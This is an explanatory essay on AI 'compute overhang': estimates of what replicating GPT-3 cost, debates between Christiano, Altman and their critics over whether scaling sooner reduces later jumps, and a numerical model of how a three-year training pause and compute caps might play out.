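budget = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the compute used in the final run, and P is the list price per operation at full speed. For GPT-3's compute on NVIDIA A100 chips, Q × P is about $0.8 million. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, D is the share of the list price that the team actually pays, and U is the utilisation. Cottier gave plausible values for three kinds of team. Putting these values into the formula gives a budget for each.

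| Team | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI lab with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 50% | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 40% | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million |

The less experienced team needs almost nine times as much money as the leading lab and is much less likely to have it. Cottier chose many of these values by judgement and was only 70% confident in the conclusions, but GPT-NeoX-20B's main developer told him that the team had lacked compute more than talent.

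Secrecy also slowed weaker groups more than stronger ones. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, but Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner.

EleutherAI was therefore right that rich companies would catch up whatever it did, but wrong that "just about anyone" could build such a model. The cost of compute kept most people from having one for about two years. Even then, a model equal to GPT-3 became available because Meta chose to share one, and in 2024 Meta shared a model trained with 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. Limits on compute, or different choices by a few companies, could have delayed the spread further. A two-year delay is valuable if safety researchers are short of time, but they would still need methods that work when less careful developers have the same models.

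Cottier's findings also partly support the reader who wanted less publicity for Gwern's comment. He concluded that attention matters as much as publication. DeepMind, which was already interested in scaling, surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google, which was paying less attention, took about 18 months to produce PaLM. But he thought much of the attention came from excitement over OpenAI's own GPT-3 service, and a forum post could have added little to that.

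### Years of intermediate models

The strongest reply to the urgency argument is that the sudden jump never came. The hundredfold increase took about four years, so researchers could study several intermediate models along the way, and from 2022 they could examine the internals of a model as large as GPT-3. Anyone who gave up a five-year research project in 2020 because they expected the increase within months acted too soon.

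The intermediate models were less useful as a warning than this suggests, because developers kept some of them secret. DeepMind finished Gopher about a year before announcing it, and OpenAI waited seven months to announce GPT-4. People can also keep finding abilities in a model long after its release, for instance by writing better prompts, so early safety tests may underestimate what it can do.

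A slower scale-up also did not remove the longer deadline. In early 2022, a commenter on Jones's post reported that many engineers training large models expected human-level AI in five to ten years, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance at 50% by 2030. These forecasts did not depend on a hundredfold jump within months, and developers later passed even the thousandfold increase.

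Safety research made progress in those years, though perhaps not enough. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, including at following their developers' specifications, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. It also considers the problem of making models resist deliberate attacks unsolved. These are one researcher's intuitions, hence the "fake graphs" of the title. If they are correct, the extra years were useful but too few, and the people who turned to GPT-like systems in 2020 chose the right subject, even though they expected the danger too early.

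## Overhang as a reason to build sooner

In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, another forum post from July 2020, the user orthonormal wrote that scaling "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". Jones quoted this more hopeful remark near the top of his forecast, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and replied that the overhang might already exist.

If developers have room to scale AI up suddenly, each larger model they train uses up some of that room. Someone who fears a sudden jump might therefore want developers to scale up now, while each step is still fairly small. By 2023 this argument was part of OpenAI's public case for building AGI soon.

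### From Gwern to OpenAI

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern listed things that might interrupt scaling. Gwern argued that hostile researchers or a recession would do little lasting harm, because developers could make up the delay later "as long as hardware progress continues, creating an overhang". But a war over Taiwan could wreck the factories that make the chips, and Gwern expected that to set chip progress back by at least several years. A delay therefore builds up an overhang only if chips keep improving in the meantime.

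Alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the overhang argument to defend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he had helped develop at OpenAI. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Critics argued that RLHF made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

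He thought the same about scaling. If safety advocates slowed it down, developers would later scale up faster from a lower level of spending. He would rather the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because few buyers could afford another tenfold increase after a $10 billion run. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he wanted that period to be long.

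A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He distinguished whether AGI comes soon or late from whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. An early AGI, he argued, would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

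Altman did not want growth to be as fast as possible, and OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increased the compute used for new models.

### How much time comes back

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture criticized Christiano's reasoning. It argued that when progress is exponential, a small push now can bring a catastrophe much closer, and that such pushes would soon add up if every alignment researcher accepted them. It also saw no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. To show others what a model can already do, a researcher may first have to find a better way of using it, which everyone can then build on.

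Christiano answered with rough numbers. Suppose that making AI look better today speeds up progress by a year, but that progress later slows by half a year because developers have already taken the easy gains. AGI then arrives half a year sooner. Society has lost one year now and gained half a year near the end. If a year near the end is worth twice as much for safety, the two cancel out. In general, the push is worthwhile only if

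r × v > 1

where r is the share of the lost time that comes back and v is the value of a late year relative to an early one.

He guessed that r was about 0.5 for improvements to AI agents, but could accept anything from 0 to 0.9. If r is 0.9, a late year needs to be worth only slightly more than an early one, but if r is 0.2, it must be worth five times as much. His guesses for v ranged from about 2 for technical work on risk to more than 10 for most of what the safety community was doing at the time.

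The value of r depends on which kind of progress someone speeds up. If all progress happens a day earlier, AGI comes a day earlier, so Christiano reasoned that r must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thought it was positive for software, where a neglected area can catch up quickly once it gets funding, but well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips, which means more chips now also speed up progress later.

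Christiano said the argument did not justify going faster in 2023. He thought the world would probably have been safer if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, or GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because further scaling would then have been slow and expensive. But he believed that faster progress had gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. His critics agreed that this change had happened but dated it to GPT-2. Christiano therefore thought the overhang made acceleration less harmful than it looked, whereas Altman saw it as a reason to prefer that AGI arrive early.

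Other people doubted that the speed of a takeoff depended much on overhangs at all. In a forum debate about OpenAI's strategy, one participant objected that it depends mostly on the technology, so a company can bring AGI forward but cannot choose to have a slow takeoff. Another replied by comparing two possible worlds:

| World | Chance of survival if companies speed up | Chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|
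| Takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter a lot, and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |

If the two worlds are equally likely, speeding up gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. Nearly all the difference comes from the assumption that speeding up makes survival ten times as likely in the second world. If speeding up raised the chance there from 5% to only 6%, the two policies would be equally good.

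### A three-year pause in numbers

A small model shows when a pause leads to a jump. Let the largest training run today have size 1. Suppose each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation every year, and developers double their spending on chips every year. The largest run they can afford then triples each year. A government now holds training runs at size 1 for three years, while developers go on buying chips to serve their customers. When the limit ends, the largest possible run has grown by

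jump = (q × m)^T = (1.5 × 2)^3 = 27

where q is the yearly improvement in chips per dollar, m is the yearly growth in spending on chips and T is the length of the pause in years.

To compare policies, suppose also that once runs reach size 27, AI begins to show dangerous behaviour that researchers can study, and that at size 729 it can transform the world. Call the time before size 27 the early years and the time from 27 to 729 the late years.

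| Policy or obstacle | Growth after the pause | Early years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Limit ends all at once | 27-fold immediately, then threefold a year | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Limit ends all at once, but chip spending stayed flat during the pause | 3.4-fold immediately, then threefold a year | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Engineers can enlarge runs only fourfold a year | Fourfold a year | 5.4 | 2.4 |
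| The legal limit rises ninefold a year | Ninefold a year | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Opponents of a pause worry about the case in the second row. A run of size 27 becomes possible on the same date as it would have without the pause, but researchers miss the chance to study models of sizes 3 and 9 first. The only gain is that the world's best models are less capable during those three years.

If chip spending instead stops growing during the pause, only the improvement in the chips themselves accumulates, so the jump is a factor of 1.5^3, or about 3.4, which is little more than a normal year's growth. The pause then adds 1.9 early years without reducing the number of late ones.

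The fourth row assumes that developers have the chips but need experience with each size of run before they can manage the next. Its growth rate of fourfold a year is about how fast the largest known run grew between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The pause adds 2.4 early years and leaves 0.6 fewer late years, so it is worth having unless a late year is worth more than about 3.8 early ones. It would therefore be worth having under Christiano's lower guess of 2, but not under his guess of more than 10.

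At fourfold growth, developers would take more than eleven years after the pause to return to the trend they would have followed without it. The general formula is

catch-up time = T × ln g / (ln r − ln g)

where g is the yearly growth without a pause and r is now the yearly growth allowed afterwards. With a legal limit that rises ninefold a year, they would catch up in exactly three years. That policy avoids a sudden jump but exchanges 1.5 late years for 1.5 early ones, which is a bad bargain for anyone who values late years more. If the limit only tripled each year, developers would never catch up, and the full three-year delay would last. A government that wants a pause to help must therefore plan how to end it.

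At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance about 20-fold in three years. Under a limit on the size of training runs, developers could use these improvements immediately in runs of the permitted size. Models would keep improving during the pause as if runs had grown 20-fold, and the 27-fold jump in compute would follow at the end. If the government banned all training of new models instead, both gains would arrive together when the ban ended, equivalent to a jump in compute of more than 500-fold.

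The jump could also exceed 27-fold under a limit on size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements save more compute in larger runs, so some of their benefit would be unavailable until the limit ended.

### Whether scaling uses up chips or attracts more

The model takes growth in chip spending as given, but scaling affects how much people invest. If a more impressive AI system leads investors to build more data centres, scaling up early can leave more unused computing power than there was before.

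A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano considered this estimate far too high. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest. He also complained that people credited so many separate events with driving AI investment that the claimed effects added up to far more than the total investment.

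Spending since 2020 gives some support to both sides. The cost of the largest known training run grew nearly a hundredfold, while the budgets available for such runs grew about tenfold. New investment therefore restored only part of the room that scaling had used up.

The supply of chips fits Christiano's view better. He predicted in 2023 that labs would get one quick boost if they bought every available chip, but that the next would be slower because chipmakers would have to raise production and then build new factories. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has since slowed, as he expected. But the world has far more chips than it would have had without the boom, and they would all be available to whoever made the next large improvement in algorithms.

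Altman's plans made this objection more pointed. After writing that less overhang would be safer, he set out to raise money for manufacturing AI chips. The forum essay *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts the two, since a larger supply of chips adds to the stock of compute that is supposed to be dangerous. Its author later commented under another copy of the essay that it had, unfortunately, "aged quite well", noting that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

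A defender of Altman could answer that chips create an overhang only if they are not used for training. If the largest training run grows as fast as the stock of chips, there is never a jump. That is true in the three-year model as long as nothing interrupts training. But a larger stock makes the jump bigger if a government later imposes a pause, and it lets developers run more copies of the first AGI. According to Christiano's analysis, chips are also the worst thing to speed up, because none of the lost time is recovered later.

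OpenAI also stood to gain from the argument that building AGI soon was the careful choice. A reader of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* suspected that Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do. They accepted that short timelines might in principle make coordination easier, but thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had reported delaying GPT-4's release to avoid speeding up the field, which would be odd for a company that believed sooner was safer.

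*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping and promises to act well once climate change becomes a crisis. Even if the oil company's managers were sincere, their profits might lead them to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes.

These suspicions are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show it is wrong. Orthonormal made the basic point more than two years before Altman did. Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, although he too had a personal interest, in defending his own past research.

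### Which overhang gets smaller

One reader could not see how an early AGI would mean less overhang. If AGI arrived within a few years, developers would still be far from the largest training runs they could afford, leaving a lot of room to scale up. Another reader said Altman probably meant that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might be enough to run it once somebody built it.

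The objection and the reply used "overhang" in different senses. The objection was about how much larger developers could make their training runs, and the reply was about how much computing power would exist compared with what an AGI needed. Building AGI early can leave a lot of room for larger training runs but little computing power relative to what an AGI needs. The argument for building sooner therefore fails if it infers that few copies of the first AGI will be able to run from the claim that larger training runs use up the room to scale.

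The first reader then separated two ways AGI might take ten years. Developers could work steadily and finish after a decade, or they could stop for a decade and then build it almost at once. Only the second ends in a large jump. Altman did not distinguish between them when he compared short and long timelines, so his comparison counts against a long halt followed by a sudden restart, but not against slower, continuous progress.

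Delay may still increase the number of copies of a model that can be run. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that the longer people put off the final model, the smaller it will be compared with the resources used to train it. In one example, a future "GPT-7" takes a hundred million chips to train but fewer than a hundred to run. Once training ends, its owner could run more than a million copies on the same chips.

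Building sooner does not clearly avoid this, because larger training runs also widen the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. That gap may not matter much. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, on the AI Impacts blog, accepted that a single training run could give the world a great deal of an ability it previously lacked. But the commenter thought small changes in the gap should rarely affect decisions, because the absolute cost of running a model matters more. If a copy costs ten cents an hour to run, it will spread widely whether training cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

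### Whether other technologies caught up after a delay

If delays create overhangs, progress in other technologies might also stop for a while and then return quickly to its old trend. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for such cases in 2023 and found no clear example.

This weakens the idea that catching up is a general law, but chips may make AI an exception. Progress can return to its old trend only if something useful builds up while it is stopped. During a limit on training runs, chips would keep improving and developers would keep buying them for other uses. By contrast, a war that stops work on taller buildings probably also takes away the steel and the builders. A fair test needs a technology whose main input kept improving during the interruption, and such cases are hard to find.

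Gwern gives hard drives as an example of an interruption to production itself. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, hard-drive prices never returned to their earlier trend after floods in Thailand damaged factories there. Gwern explained this by the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as manufacturers make more of a product. Because they made fewer drives, manufacturers learned less about how to make them cheaply. The example suggests that a pause that also cut chip production would cause a lasting delay, as in the third row of the table.

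AI Impacts had also run an early test of Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later. It compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, an underlying trend sets the pace, so progress slows after an early advance until the trend catches up, and the advance makes no difference in the long run. In the other, advances arrive at random and build on each other, so a large one brings every later goal closer, with no later slowdown to offset it. In the data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to slow the progress that followed.

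That counts against Christiano, but only slightly. The researchers called the work very preliminary, had a small and probably incomplete dataset, and did no rigorous statistics. They had also mostly studied technologies that were still growing exponentially, so their data could not show the slowdown Christiano expects when buyers run short of money or chips.

### Pauses and compute caps in 2025 and 2026

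Opponents of a ban on large training runs argue that it would lead to the kind of jump in AI capabilities it was meant to prevent.

The worry has grown as data centres have become larger. In late 2026 the largest known site could do a 90-day training run about 13 times the size of Grok 4's. If a three-year pause began now and the largest site tripled its computing power each year, its owner could then attempt a run about 350 times the size of Grok 4's. Chip purchases would probably continue during the pause, because customers want more computing power than the industry can supply and final training runs take only a small part of developers' budgets. A limit that covered only final training runs would therefore be closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

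Supporters of limits can reply that governments could also restrict chip production or data centre construction, so that less unused compute accumulates. Governments could also raise the limit a little each year instead of removing it all at once, which some people in these debates call a soft pause. Raising the limit gradually is also meant to keep the law enforceable, since cheaper chips would eventually let small groups break a fixed limit. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion to limit the growth of training compute was a mild version of the same idea.

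Algorithmic progress is harder to limit. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would hardly have slowed Anthropic in 2026, since most of its models that year took less compute to train. As algorithms improve, a government would have to lower its limit about 20-fold over three years to keep models at the same level of ability, according to the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

Some proposals therefore restrict research too. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that would cap the size of training runs and prohibit certain research that could make AI more capable. If the agreement worked, developers would have no unused chips or better methods to exploit when it ended, at least in the countries that complied.

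Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre from its electricity use, but developing a new method may take only a few chips. Porian and colleagues used about $6,000 of computing, at GPT-3's prices, to show why the 2020 scaling advice had been wrong. A limit on compute would not have stopped their work, though it would slow the discovery of methods whose benefits appear only in very large runs.
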